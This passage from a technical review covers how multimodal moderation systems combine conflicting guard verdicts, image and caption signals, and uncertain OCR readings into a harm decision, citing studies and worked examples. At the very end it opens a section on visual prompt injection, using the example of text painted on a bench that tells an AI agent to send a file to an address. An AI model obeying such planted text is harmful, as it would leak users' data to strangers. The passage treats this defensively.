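and $s$ follows the same pattern as $h$. The result is 0.47 safe, 0.47 harmful and 0.05 unknown. Yager's rule, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, skips the division and moves the contradictory 0.81 to unknown. That leaves 0.09 safe, 0.09 harmful and 0.82 unknown.

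These outputs would lead a safety system to act very differently. Suppose it blocks an image when harmful exceeds 0.5 and asks for a review when unknown exceeds 0.3. With Dempster's rule it does neither, so it publishes an image that one guard was 90% sure was harmful. That decision is also sensitive to small changes in the guards' scores. If the second guard had given 0.92 to harmful instead of 0.90, Dempster's rule would have returned 0.53 for harmful and the system would have blocked the image. With Yager's rule, the system asks for a review in both cases.

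With three possible verdicts, Dempster's rule can give full belief to one that both guards rated very unlikely, as Lotfi Zadeh pointed out decades ago. Suppose one guard gives 0.99 to "threat" and 0.01 to "quotation", and the other gives 0.99 to "joke" and 0.01 to "quotation". "Quotation" is the only verdict that both allow, so the rule gives it a belief of 1. Much of the problem disappears if each guard keeps a little belief for "unknown". If each gives 0.98 to its preferred verdict, 0.01 to "quotation" and 0.01 to "unknown", the result is 0.49 for "threat", 0.49 for "joke" and 0.015 for "quotation". But "unknown" then gets only 0.005, which still doesn't signal that the guards contradicted each other.

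Yager's rule has its own weakness: with three guards, the result can depend on the order in which their verdicts are combined. Suppose the third guard also gives 0.9 to harmful and 0.1 to unknown. Dempster's rule returns 0.91 for harmful in any order. Yager's rule returns 0.83 for harmful if the two opposed guards are combined first, but 0.10 for harmful and 0.89 for unknown if the two that agree are combined first. A system that uses Yager's rule should therefore fix the order in advance or combine all the verdicts in one step, which gives 0.10 for harmful in this example.

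Both rules assume that the sources are independent, which is doubtful for two guards built on the same base model. They also assume that the sources measure the same thing. If a developer enters the bench photo's image classifier as "0.9 safe", Dempster's rule will return 0.47 for harmful, and the threat may go through. But the classifier scored only the scenery, so for the safety of the whole post, all of its belief should be assigned to unknown ($u_1 = 1$). The sources then no longer conflict, and both rules return the text classifier's scores unchanged, at 0.9 harmful and 0.1 unknown.

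### Learning how much each source knows

The guards' values for unknown have to come from somewhere. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, trained networks to produce them. They extended evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues had introduced in 2018 for a single input, to several inputs at once. Each network examines one view of an item, for example a photo of a bird or a written description of it, and outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The belief in each class and the unknown part are

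$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)$$

With two classes, 18 units of evidence for harmful and none for safe give $S = 20$. The resulting masses are 0.9 for harmful and 0.1 for unknown, as in the example above. Dempster's rule then combines the views.

Han and colleagues tested this on six datasets of digits, birds, faces, scenes, objects and human actions. On faces, their method was 92.0% accurate, compared with 84.4% for the best competing method. On scenes, it was 67.7% accurate, compared with 53.0%. The competing methods used only their best single view, so some of the gain comes from having more information. In a separate test, Han and colleagues gave every method all the views and added noise to half of the views. Their method lost less accuracy than the others. A noisy view yields little evidence, so it gets a high $u$ and has little influence.

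Dempster's rule works for a blurred picture but not for two clear views that contradict each other, because the combined uncertainty can never be larger than the smaller of the two original uncertainties. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, object to this with the example of two people watching someone draw coloured balls from a box. One has normal vision and reports a red ball, while the other is colour-blind and reports a green one. An outsider who doesn't know that one of them is colour-blind should not become more certain after hearing both.

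They remedy this by averaging the evidence. In the example with two guards, 18 units of evidence for safe and 18 for harmful become 9 each, which gives 0.45 safe, 0.45 harmful and 0.10 unknown.

| Rule | Opposite verdicts (safe, harmful, unknown) | Two harmful verdicts (safe, harmful, unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 | 0, 0.99, 0.01 |
| Yager | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | 0, 0.99, 0.01 |
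| Averaged evidence | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |

Averaging stops the unknown part from shrinking here, but doesn't make it grow. It is 0.10 whether the guards agree or contradict each other, because its formula, $2u_1u_2/(u_1+u_2)$, doesn't include their verdicts. Xu and colleagues write that uncertainty would increase for conflicting items, but they prove only that it increases when the added view is itself more uncertain. They also checked the uncertainty values on noisy views, not on confident views that contradicted each other.

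They do define a separate measure of conflict, which multiplies the distance between two verdicts by the certainty behind both:

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k^A - p_k^B| \times (1-u^A)(1-u^B)$$

where $p_k$ is the belief in class $k$ plus an equal share of the unknown part. For the opposed guards this is $0.90 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$, and for guards that agree it is 0. Xu and colleagues use it mainly in training, to push the views towards agreement. A safety system could also use it to decide which images need a review.

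Xu and colleagues tested accuracy under conflict by adding noise to some views and replacing others with views from a different class. On faces, their method was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the 2021 method. On birds, the only dataset that pairs pictures with text, their method was right 76.5% of the time and the 2021 method 73.4%. Without the conflicts, the bird figures were 98.5% and 90.6%, so accuracy fell by 22 points for the newer method and 17 for the older one.

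*Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives less weight to any view that differs from the rest. On handwritten digits, raising the share of conflicting items from 0 to 60% lowered the method's accuracy by 6.8 points and its predecessor's by 10.1. But with only two views, such as an image and its text, each differs from the other by the same amount, so the conflict measure can't identify which one is wrong.

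With three views, this method would be dangerous in the bench example. If the picture and caption are rated entirely "safe" and the words entirely "harmful", the words get a weight of only 0.23 because they differ from the other two parts. The combined value for harmful is then also 0.23, lower than the plain average of 0.33. Giving less weight to the view that disagrees makes sense when all the views show the same bird, but in a post, that view may be the one that matters.

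### Why one source's doubt may not match another's

All of these methods compare one network's uncertainty with another's. Zhang, Cai Xu (who led the 2024 work) and colleagues argue in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) that this comparison may be meaningless. Training rewards each network for assigning more evidence to the right class than to the wrong ones, but it does not put the networks' evidence on a common scale. In a small experiment, changing only one network's depth changed how much evidence it produced from the same input.

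The effect on a safety decision could be large. Suppose the second guard is as reliable as before but produces 6 units of evidence instead of 18. Its verdict becomes 0.75 harmful and 0.25 unknown. Dempster's rule now gives 0.69 to safe and 0.23 to harmful, so the earlier tie becomes a clear majority for publishing only because the two guards use different scales.

One remedy is a separate network, called a router, that takes all the views as input and sets their weights. Over eight datasets, its calibration error averaged 18.2%, compared with 26.5% for the best earlier method. The 2024 conflict-aware method had a larger calibration error than the 2021 method on all eight. On handwritten digits, the 2024 method was right 98% of the time with a calibration error of 65%, so its average confidence must have been only about a third. A system with such low confidence would send many correct verdicts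 to reviewers.

The router was still 0.91 points more accurate on average than the best method that calibrated or rescaled each network's uncertainty separately. The gain is modest, and developers who already calibrate their detectors may not find it worth adding another network. The router's weights correlated strongly with each network's overall accuracy (0.78) but only weakly with whether a network was right about a particular item (0.18), so they offer little help to a moderator deciding which network to trust on that item.

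None of these methods has been shown to work on threats or slurs. They were built for items whose views all belong to the same class, so they suit two guards judging the same image but not a photo and its caption, which can belong to different classes.

### Which input a vision-language model follows

A single vision-language model given a picture and a text must also resolve conflicts between them, without an explicit rule. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested four 7-billion-parameter models on mismatched pairs, such as a photo of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Each model had to say what was in the image or what the caption said. The pairs came from five datasets of everyday objects, animals and birds.

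Almost every model was less accurate when the image and caption disagreed than when it was given only one of them, and most of its mistakes came from answering with the wrong source. Models differed in which source they favoured. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision tended to answer from the image even when asked about the caption. LLaVA-1.5 favoured the caption on two datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL favoured it on two others but was fairly balanced elsewhere. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will favour the image, or that a replacement model will have the same bias.

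Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. Probes on the later layers could recover both the image's label and the caption's, and could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the two matched. So the activations encoded the mismatch even when the models' answers didn't reflect it. An operator with access to a model's activations might be able to use such a probe to flag conflicts, but most customers of commercial models don't have that access.

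Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for these differences. They used 2,765 factual questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. They blurred the image to six degrees and replaced words in the passage with random ones to six degrees, which gave 36 versions of every question. For each version they measured how strongly four small open models preferred the passage's answer:

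$$\log\frac{P(\text{text answer})}{P(\text{image answer})} \approx \beta_T\,e_T + \beta_V\,e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the passage and the image, measured by showing the model each one alone. $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it receives only the question. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the only fitted parameters. An unbiased Bayesian observer would have both weights at 1, and the models departed from this in different directions.

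Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on versions with at most one degraded source, then tested them on new questions with both sources degraded. The formula explained 80 to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident source did 22 to 35 percentage points worse. The weights also worked almost unchanged when the researchers instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant.

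A model can give more weight to images and still follow the text. On photos of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave evidence from the passage only 0.68 times the weight of evidence from the image. But the passage supplied 2.88 times as much evidence, because its answer was written out while the model had to work out the image's answer. The passage's total contribution, its weight multiplied by its amount of evidence, was therefore 1.94 times the image's, and the model usually followed the text. On scanned documents, the passage's advantage in evidence was smaller, and the two contributions were almost equal.

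### From factual questions to safety judgements

If a model applied this formula to the bench, with equal weights and no initial preference, the words would contribute $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2$ towards harmful and the picture $\log(0.02/0.98) = -3.9$. The total of $-1.7$ corresponds to a 16% probability of harm, lower even than the plain average of the three scores. This would be one explanation for why harmless material diluted the risk signal in joint guards in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

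But the experiments don't show that models judge safety this way. Each question had two mutually exclusive answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, whereas the scenery in the bench picture isn't evidence against the threat. Barua and colleagues also counted neither answer as correct, so they measured which source a model follows, not how often it is right. In both studies the text was typed, but the bench's scenery and threat are in the same image, so a preference for images over text doesn't predict which of them the model will act on.

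The findings apply more directly when a caption contradicts the words in a picture. Suppose a user photographs a written threat and adds a caption calling it an advertisement. On scanned documents, where the answer often depends on small lettering, mild blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the answer in the image to the one in the passage. A guard with the same tendency could follow the caption as soon as the lettering became slightly hard to read. No one has tested this with threats, but a developer could easily do so by blurring the images in a set of labelled posts and adding false captions.

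A moderation system has to either publish a post or block it, so it can't just report that the image and text disagree, as a model could if they disagreed about the colour of the sky. Publishing a harmful post and blocking a harmless one also have different consequences. Even a model that weighed the evidence like an ideal Bayesian would therefore need a policy for how likely harm must be before it blocks a post.

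### Declaring the evidence insufficient

Sometimes the policy shows what information is missing. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the published rules of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. It breaks their policies into 93 small rules, each about what the material shows, its setting or audience, or its purpose, and records how the rules affect one another. One policy, for instance, bans content that depicts, advocates or mocks sexual violence, but a purpose rule overrides the ban when someone shares the content to raise awareness or condemn the violence.

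A case is decidable if the rules that apply lead to a single outcome, and underdetermined if missing context could change that outcome. To label a case underdetermined, the system has to name the missing fact and the rule that depends on it; general doubt isn't enough. Of the benchmark's 2,166 image-text pairs, 1,248 are underdetermined. Lu and colleagues deliberately included this many, so the share on a platform would be different.

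Under a policy that bans threats but allows people to quote them for prevention, the complete anti-bullying poster is decidable, since the line about telling a teacher shows its purpose. A photo cropped to the speech bubble is underdetermined, because a printed bubble suggests a poster but the line that would prove it is missing. The bench is harder to classify because someone could always claim that the threat belongs to a film or an art project. If every imaginable excuse counted, nothing would be decidable. Under the benchmark's guidelines, annotators must not assume a benign purpose without evidence, and models are instructed not to answer "underdetermined" just because some information could theoretically be missing. By that standard, the bench is decidable and breaks the rule.

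Models are poor at telling "decidable" cases from "underdetermined" ones. Lu and colleagues scored them by averaging the F1 scores for the two labels. Guessing by coin toss would score about 50.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 |

The three commercial models now have successors, which may do better. But Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, scored higher than all three, so a lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain their scores. Adding the relevant rules and their relations to the prompt changed the scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points.

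Models seem to misjudge in both directions whether they have enough information to decide. When the text, the image and the pair were all insufficient, GPT-5.4 was right only 10.6% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest, based on these cases, that stronger models may force a decision when they should preserve uncertainty. But GPT-5.4 was also right only 16.2% of the time when all three were sufficient, and a model that always forced a decision should have done very well on those cases.

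Even when given the missing context, models often fail to use it consistently. The best model got every version right in only 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the experts. Asking a user about the purpose of a post will therefore help only if the system can apply the answer.

The benchmark covers nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries, but not threats or slurs. Lu and colleagues also removed cases in which the image and text supported conflicting interpretations. The benchmark therefore tests whether models notice missing context, but reveals little about whether they can handle contradictory evidence.

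### An order of precedence

The policies behind RuleSafe-VL give a useful hint about which signal should win. Of the 31 cases in which one rule overrides another, 30 run from a purpose rule to a content rule. A harmless purpose can excuse harmful content, but harmless content elsewhere in the post can't. A safety system could follow the same logic in four steps:

1. Set aside any harmful words that an exception in the policy covers, provided that the image contains evidence for the exception.
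2. If harmful words or pictures remain and there is no sign of an exception, treat the post as harmful, however low the other parts score.
3. If an exception is possible but unproven, a check has failed, or two verdicts on the same thing contradict each other, make no automatic decision.
4. Otherwise, treat the post as harmless.

The threat on the bench stops at the second step. Neither the scenery nor the caption about the weather is evidence of an exception, so their low scores don't matter.

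The anti-bullying poster passes the first step because its printed line presents the threat as something to report. If a pupil wrote the threat on the poster in marker pen, the same printed line would still be there, so a check that receives only the transcript would excuse that version too. The system should accept an exception only after a person or model has examined the image and confirmed that the line refers to the threat. If that isn't clear, the post goes to the third step. Someone could also print a threat in a speech bubble, add a line about telling a teacher and send the image to a victim. The victim's name or photo would be a reason to reject the exception, but this order of steps can't stop every such disguise.

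A post with an unreadable sign goes to the third step, since the system can't determine whether the words are harmful. If the caption also contains a threat, the post stops at the second step, regardless of the sign.

The most serious objection is that a fixed order ignores how likely and how severe the harm is. Street photos often contain blurred shop signs and number plates, almost all of them harmless, and the third step would hold up every such photo. At the second step, an ambiguous lyric that barely reaches the text threshold is treated the same as an explicit threat. A critic could reasonably prefer to estimate the probability of harm for each post and weigh it against how bad each kind of mistake would be.

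That would be better if the estimates were good enough, but for the two posters they aren't, because their picture and text scores are identical. The order is most useful for deciding what each signal can be evidence about, which keeps a harmless bench in the picture from counting as evidence against a threat in the text. Probabilities should then determine how strong the evidence has to be at each step. An unreadable sign should hold up a post only when its words are likely enough to be harmful to justify the delay. A large handwritten sign in the middle of the picture is a better reason to wait than a shop front in the background.

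## Carrying reading errors into the risk estimate

To judge whether an unreadable sign justifies a delay, a system has to estimate how likely the sign's words are to be harmful. That depends on whether the image contains text, what the text says, and whether those words are harmful. A text classifier assesses only the last of these, and it returns the same score for a given string whether the OCR engine had high confidence in every letter or in only half of them.

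Suppose someone has scratched a sentence into a park bench, and the OCR engine transcribes it as "I will bill you on Friday". The classifier gives this sentence a risk score of 0.02, which may be perfectly calibrated, because hardly anyone who writes it is making a threat. But if the engine misread "kill" as "bill", the classifier has scored the wrong sentence.

A transcript doesn't prove that the picture contains text. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested OCR models on a wide range of scripts. On average, they returned text in the wrong script 68.4% of the time and returned nothing only 6.0% of the time. The paper suggests that some models have learned to output something even for a blank image. English lettering is much easier to read, but a model that does this might still transcribe cracks in a bench as words. A separate text detector is a safer source for the probability that the picture contains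 text.

### Adding up the possible readings

Instead of scoring only the likeliest reading, the system can score each plausible one and weight the scores by probability:

$$R_{\text{text}} = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{image})\; r(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible reading, $P(x \mid \text{image})$ is the probability that it is correct, and $r(x)$ is the text classifier's score for it. If the scratched word is "bill" with a probability of 70% and a risk of 0.02, and "kill" with a probability of 30% and a risk of 0.95, the result is

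$$0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 0.299$$

The most likely reading alone gives 0.02, about one-fifteenth of the sum. If there is only an 80% chance that the scratches are writing, the system multiplies the sum by 0.8, which gives 0.24.

A weighted average is right here because at most one of the readings can be correct, though it was the wrong rule for combining the picture, the extracted text and the caption. The result replaces the text score in whatever rule combines the parts. With scores of 0.02 for the picture and 0.05 for the caption, a noisy-OR gives a combined risk of 0.35.

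The system should keep the possible readings as well as the sum. The sentence on the bench scores 0.30, but its risk is either 0.02 or 0.95 depending on which reading is correct, and a closer look could show which. A perfectly legible song lyric could also score 0.30, but reading it again would not change the score.

The formula comes from work on searching scanned documents. In *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS*, Kumar and Ré (2011) describe an insurance company searching for claims that mention a Ford. On one form, the most likely reading is "F0 rd", with a probability of 0.21, while "Ford" has a probability of 0.12. A search of only the most likely readings misses the claim, but a search of all readings returns it with a probability of 0.12. Their version counts each reading as a match or not, while a moderation system uses a risk score instead.

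Kumar and Ré also measured how keeping more readings affects a search. In scanned acts of the US Congress, searching only the most likely readings found 28% of the passages that matched a query about laws, though every result was correct. Searching all the readings found every match, but only a quarter of the results were correct. A moderator who blocked a post for any possible harmful reading would have the same problem. Weighting each reading by its probability limits this, since a 1% chance of "kill" adds less than 0.01 to the sum.

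Keeping every reading also took over two minutes instead of about one second. As a compromise, Kumar and Ré split each line into pieces and kept the best few readings of each piece, which found 76% of the matches in around ten seconds. For example, three readings for each of five words cover $3^5 = 243$ possible sentences. Because the saving comes from combining readings this way, it applies to any OCR engine that can return alternatives, even though the software they used is old.

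The listed readings may not cover all the possibilities. "F0 rd" and "Ford" together account for only a third of the probability. If an engine gives "bill" 60% and "kill" 25%, the remaining 15% belongs to unlisted readings. The total probability of a harmful reading is 0.25 if all the unlisted readings are harmless and 0.40 if all are harmful. It is better to store both limits than to scale the two known readings up to 100%, which would hide this uncertainty.

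The same sum works for speech, with candidate transcripts in place of candidate readings. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) is a rare test of how transcription errors affect a safety decision. It ran text classifiers for toxic speech on automatic transcripts and again on transcripts that annotators had corrected. The corrections improved overall performance only slightly. They made almost no difference to false alarms on speech that mentions social groups, so most of these probably came from errors in the classifiers' scores, $r(x)$, which better reading probabilities can't correct.

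### Character scores, agreement and repeated reading

An OCR engine can calculate the probability of a reading from its scores for the individual characters. In Kumar and Ré's example, the probability of "Ford" is $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.12$. The reliability of these probabilities depends on the engine. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024) measured the calibration of commercial and open-source engines and found an important gap between the two groups on several measures, partly because the engines draw boxes of different sizes. Giving the confidence scores to a model that detects OCR errors mostly improved its performance.

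Vision-language models produce a probability for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers often average these over the whole answer, which can hide one doubtful word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.50, the usual (geometric) average is 0.96, although the probability that the whole sequence is right is 0.41. For the bench, the system needs the probability of the word that could be "kill", not an average over the sentence. Token probabilities also partly reflect which words usually follow one another, so a model can assign a high probability to a common phrase even when the text in the image is barely legible.

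Agreement between several readers can also be used to estimate confidence in a transcript, and it doesn't require access to any probabilities. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume that correct transcripts resemble one another while wrong ones contain different errors. They tested this on 1,000 PDF pages whose transcripts people had graded for accuracy. Comparing two models' transcripts predicted the grades with an F1 of 48 to 51, while asking a model to judge the transcript reached 36 to 40. The comparison was better at identifying the worst transcripts, but with two of the three reference models it was worse at identifying near-perfect ones.

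Zhang and colleagues also built a system that merges several models' readings of an image and sends the image to a stronger model when the readings disagree. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 1,000, single models averaged 852. Merging raised this to 902, and sending 7.3% of the images to the stronger model raised it to 907, so most of the gain came from merging. Low values from their entropy formula are supposed to mean agreement, but their own example with three readings, one slightly different, gives 1.09, while three identical readings give 1.10. A developer may therefore do better to compare the transcripts by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one transcript into another.

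A single model can also read the same word several times. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, gave a model the original crop of a word and four slightly shifted, recropped or resized versions. Their system discards implausibly long readings and returns a result only if at least half of the remaining readings agree and the others aren't too different.

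With LLaVA-Phi3, a small older model, the method released a reading for 89.5% of word images. Severe errors, in which the number of wrong characters is at least twice the length of the true word, fell from 33.7 to 0.3 per thousand. Selecting about the same share of images by token probability left 19.6 per thousand. However, only 76.7% of the released readings were exactly right. The method is very good at catching severe errors, such as a paragraph written for a one-word sign, but it may miss a one-letter error such as reading "kill" as "bill". It also takes 4.5 times as long as a single reading, so Gong and colleagues suggest using it only for uncertain or important crops.

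These tests of OCR scores, agreement and repeated reading measured only reading accuracy, not whether the method improves decisions about threats or slurs.

### Probing a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its output. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, November 2025) tested this on questions about text in images and videos by training probes to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was correct. The best version trained a separate probe for each layer, kept the five that did best on validation data, and took a majority vote.

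They used four benchmarks. OCRBench v2 covers many kinds of reading task, SEED-Bench-2-Plus has charts, maps and web pages, HierText has signs and documents, and EgoTextVQA has first-person videos of driving and housework. The main measure was abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
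| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Asking the model to rate its confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Comparing five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Training a model to judge the answer | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Training the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" (images only) | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Measuring attention to the image | 57.3% | 55.9% |
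| Comparing internal representations of image and answer | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Probes on internal activations | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Yao and colleagues report that their probes beat the best baselines by an average of 7.6%. The gain over the best baseline for each model is smaller, at 2.8 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. On the videos, the probes scored 73.8% with Qwen, but refusing every question would have scored about 63%, because Qwen got most of them wrong.

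Probes trained on HierText also worked when the researchers hid the text, added noise to the image or asked about text that wasn't there. They averaged 82.5% accuracy over four such tests, which suggests that they had learned general signs of uncertainty. But they didn't always transfer to other benchmarks. When trained on charts, maps and web pages, Qwen's probes averaged 53.7% on the other three benchmarks, while comparing sampled answers reached 68.0%. When trained on the more varied OCRBench v2, the probes did better than sampled answers, with 66.8% against 63.1%. A platform would therefore need to train its probes on varied examples, including handwriting and graffiti.

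A probe might also miss the silent corrections that vision-language models make. Lee, Ak and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer and found that it restored a scrambled word only when its internal representation of the word stayed close to that of the normal spelling. A probe may register such a correction as an ordinary, confident reading. Altering about 5% of the characters on a page also made errors on the unaltered words up to 7.3 times as frequent. High confidence in one word should therefore count for less when the words around it contain deliberate misspellings.

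Yao and colleagues scored only the answers to questions about text, so it is unknown how well the probes would catch misread threats. Like other probes, these work only if the operator has access to the model's activations.

### Accepting only the readings that are good enough

Once each reading has a confidence $c$, the system can accept those above a threshold $t$ and abstain on the rest. This is called selective prediction, and two numbers describe how well it works:

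$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c \geq t), \qquad \text{error}(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \geq t)$$

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The literature usually calls this error rate "risk", which is unrelated to a risk score for harmful content. Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage and the error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that accuracy on the answered cases means little without the coverage figure, since a system can look nearly perfect by answering only the easiest cases.

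Good calibration isn't enough for selective prediction. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, describe a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. Such a model that reads 80% of signs correctly and reports 80% confidence for every sign is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right readings from its wrong ones.

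Confidence should also fall when the evidence gets worse. Ortiz (2026) tested this in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, and 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and stated its confidence with each answer. Accepting every valid answer gave 98.7% coverage and a 23.6% error rate. A confidence threshold of 0.71 lowered coverage to 63.7% and the error rate to 9.4%.

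Ortiz then cut the number of frames to six. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the mean fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when its evidence is insufficient. The overall results support this only weakly, because accuracy also fell only a little, from 76.4% to 72.6%, so the missing frames may not have mattered much. At the same threshold of 0.71, the error rate was still 9.3%, though coverage fell to 53.7%.

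Two more detailed results support Ortiz's conclusion better. The first comes from questions about what a scene contains, which are probably closest to reading a sign. The model answered 81 of 100 above the threshold with either number of frames, but its wrong answers rose from 6 to 11. In a separate test using token probabilities, removing the second half of each video lowered accuracy by 5.1 points but average confidence by only 1.0. Neither test involved reading text or judging harm. A developer could run an equivalent test for moderation by shrinking a set of labelled images and checking whether confidence falls as much as accuracy.

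### Leaving doubtful fields unresolved

*Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, October 2026) shows how abstention can work in a complete pipeline. Its system checks photographs of food packages against South Africa's draft rules on health warnings. An OCR engine reads the nutrition panel twice, once as photographed and once enlarged with a margin around it. If the two readings conflict, the system leaves the value unresolved. Fixed rules then decide whether the product needs a warning, but only if the required evidence is available. Otherwise the system returns "Review" if the evidence is doubtful or "Insufficient evidence" if it is missing. It also doesn't treat failure to detect an ingredient as proof that the ingredient is absent.

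Unresolved fields go to a second reader, Qwen3-VL-8B, which can fill gaps but can't overwrite values the system has already accepted. The system then applies the same rules again. Nagayi and colleagues tested this on 60 products for which people could determine the right answer. Without the second reader, the system decided 31 of them (51.7%) and got 30 right. With it, the system decided 39 (65.0%) and got 38 right, with no new mistakes.

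The evidence behind those decisions was less accurate. Only 77% of the second reader's usable nutrition values were correct, and only 67% of those for sugar. In one case it read the sugar content of split peas as 0.7 grams per 100 grams instead of 2.7. The decision was still right, because both values are far below the limit of 10 grams.

The sum over readings works the same way for text. If the engine can't distinguish "I will kill you on Friday" from "I will kill you on Fridays" on the bench, both readings get about the same risk score, so the uncertainty hardly affects the result, whereas uncertainty between "bill" and "kill" affects it a great deal. Accuracy over all characters is therefore a poor guide to how many moderation decisions will be wrong. The food-label result is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample and a task with clear numerical limits, and it hasn't been repeated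 for threats or slurs.

### When to look again

Checking the text again is most useful when its plausible readings have risk scores on different sides of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that scores 0.02 if the word is "bill" and 0.95 if it is "kill" justifies a second check. Uncertainty between "bill" and "till" doesn't, however large it is, because the sentence is harmless either way.

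*UI-Zoomer* (2026) tests a similar rule on screenshots, but its rule depends only on uncertainty, not on the consequences of an error. The system has a model locate a button or other element several times. It zooms in only if the answers differ or the model's confidence is low, and it sets the size of the crop by how much the answers vary. This made the system up to 13.4% better at locating screen elements. Applied to text, the same approach would avoid most of the extra computation needed to read every image twice.

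A platform that runs its first check on thumbnails should keep the original image for the second. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) proves that an enlarged crop from a low-resolution copy can't contain more information than the same crop from the original. Enlarging may still help a model that handles small letters badly, but it can't restore strokes lost when the platform shrank the image. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) separates the effect of enlargement from that of extra detail by comparing crops from the shrunken image with crops from the original at the same size. If the original is also too blurred, the system needs another frame of the video or another photograph.

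A second reader can also make the risk estimate much easier to act on. Suppose it identifies the scratched word correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the first reader's. If it reads "kill", the probability of "kill" rises from 30% to 79%, and the risk rises from 0.299 to 0.76. If it reads "bill", the probability of "kill" falls to about 5% and the risk to 0.06.

### When two readers make the same mistake

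That calculation depends on the readers making independent mistakes. Take two readers that each misread 10% of signs, and suppose that whenever both misread a sign they produce the same wrong words. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of signs and both are right on 81%, so 1.2% of the readings they agree on are wrong. If they share a weakness that makes both wrong on 5% of signs, both are right on 85%, and the share of wrong readings among those they agree on rises to

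$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.85} \approx 5.6\%$$

A third reader with the same weakness would agree with the other two on those signs and make the wrong reading look even more certain.

*Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) gives an example from Manchu, a language with few digitised texts. At least one of three recognisers misread each of 73 images. On 67 of these, their readings differed, so comparing them would have revealed a problem. On the other six, all three returned the same wrong transcription. All three were wrong on only seven images, so when they failed together, they nearly always agreed. This conflicts with the assumption behind Zhang and colleagues' agreement measure, at least for small errors, since most errors in the Manchu study involved only a character or so.

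Models from the same company are especially likely to repeat each other's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, where two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. Two related Meta models did so 97% of the time when both were wrong. Sharing a developer or a basic design increased agreement on wrong answers, as did higher accuracy. Two of the best models may therefore check each other less well than their accuracy suggests.

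Probing both models doesn't avoid the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that probe errors were at least as correlated across models as errors in the models' own answers (0.28 versus 0.25 for one kind of probe). Both studies used written questions or claims, so the figures may differ when models read text in images.

Pairing a traditional OCR engine with a vision-language model works better than pairing two vision-language models. If the text on the bench is "kiil", two vision-language models might both change it to the same ordinary word, while the OCR engine would probably keep the misspelling and reveal the disagreement. But even very different readers receive the same pixels, so if a thumbnail has lost the strokes that distinguish a k from a b, both can return "bill", and only a better image can reveal the error.

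## Words in an image that give an AI agent orders

An AI agent with a perfect transcript of the words in an image still has to decide whether to act on them. A harm score can't settle this, because "Send the file to this address" should score close to zero whether the agent's user typed it or a stranger painted it on a park bench. The agent should obey it only if it came from the user.

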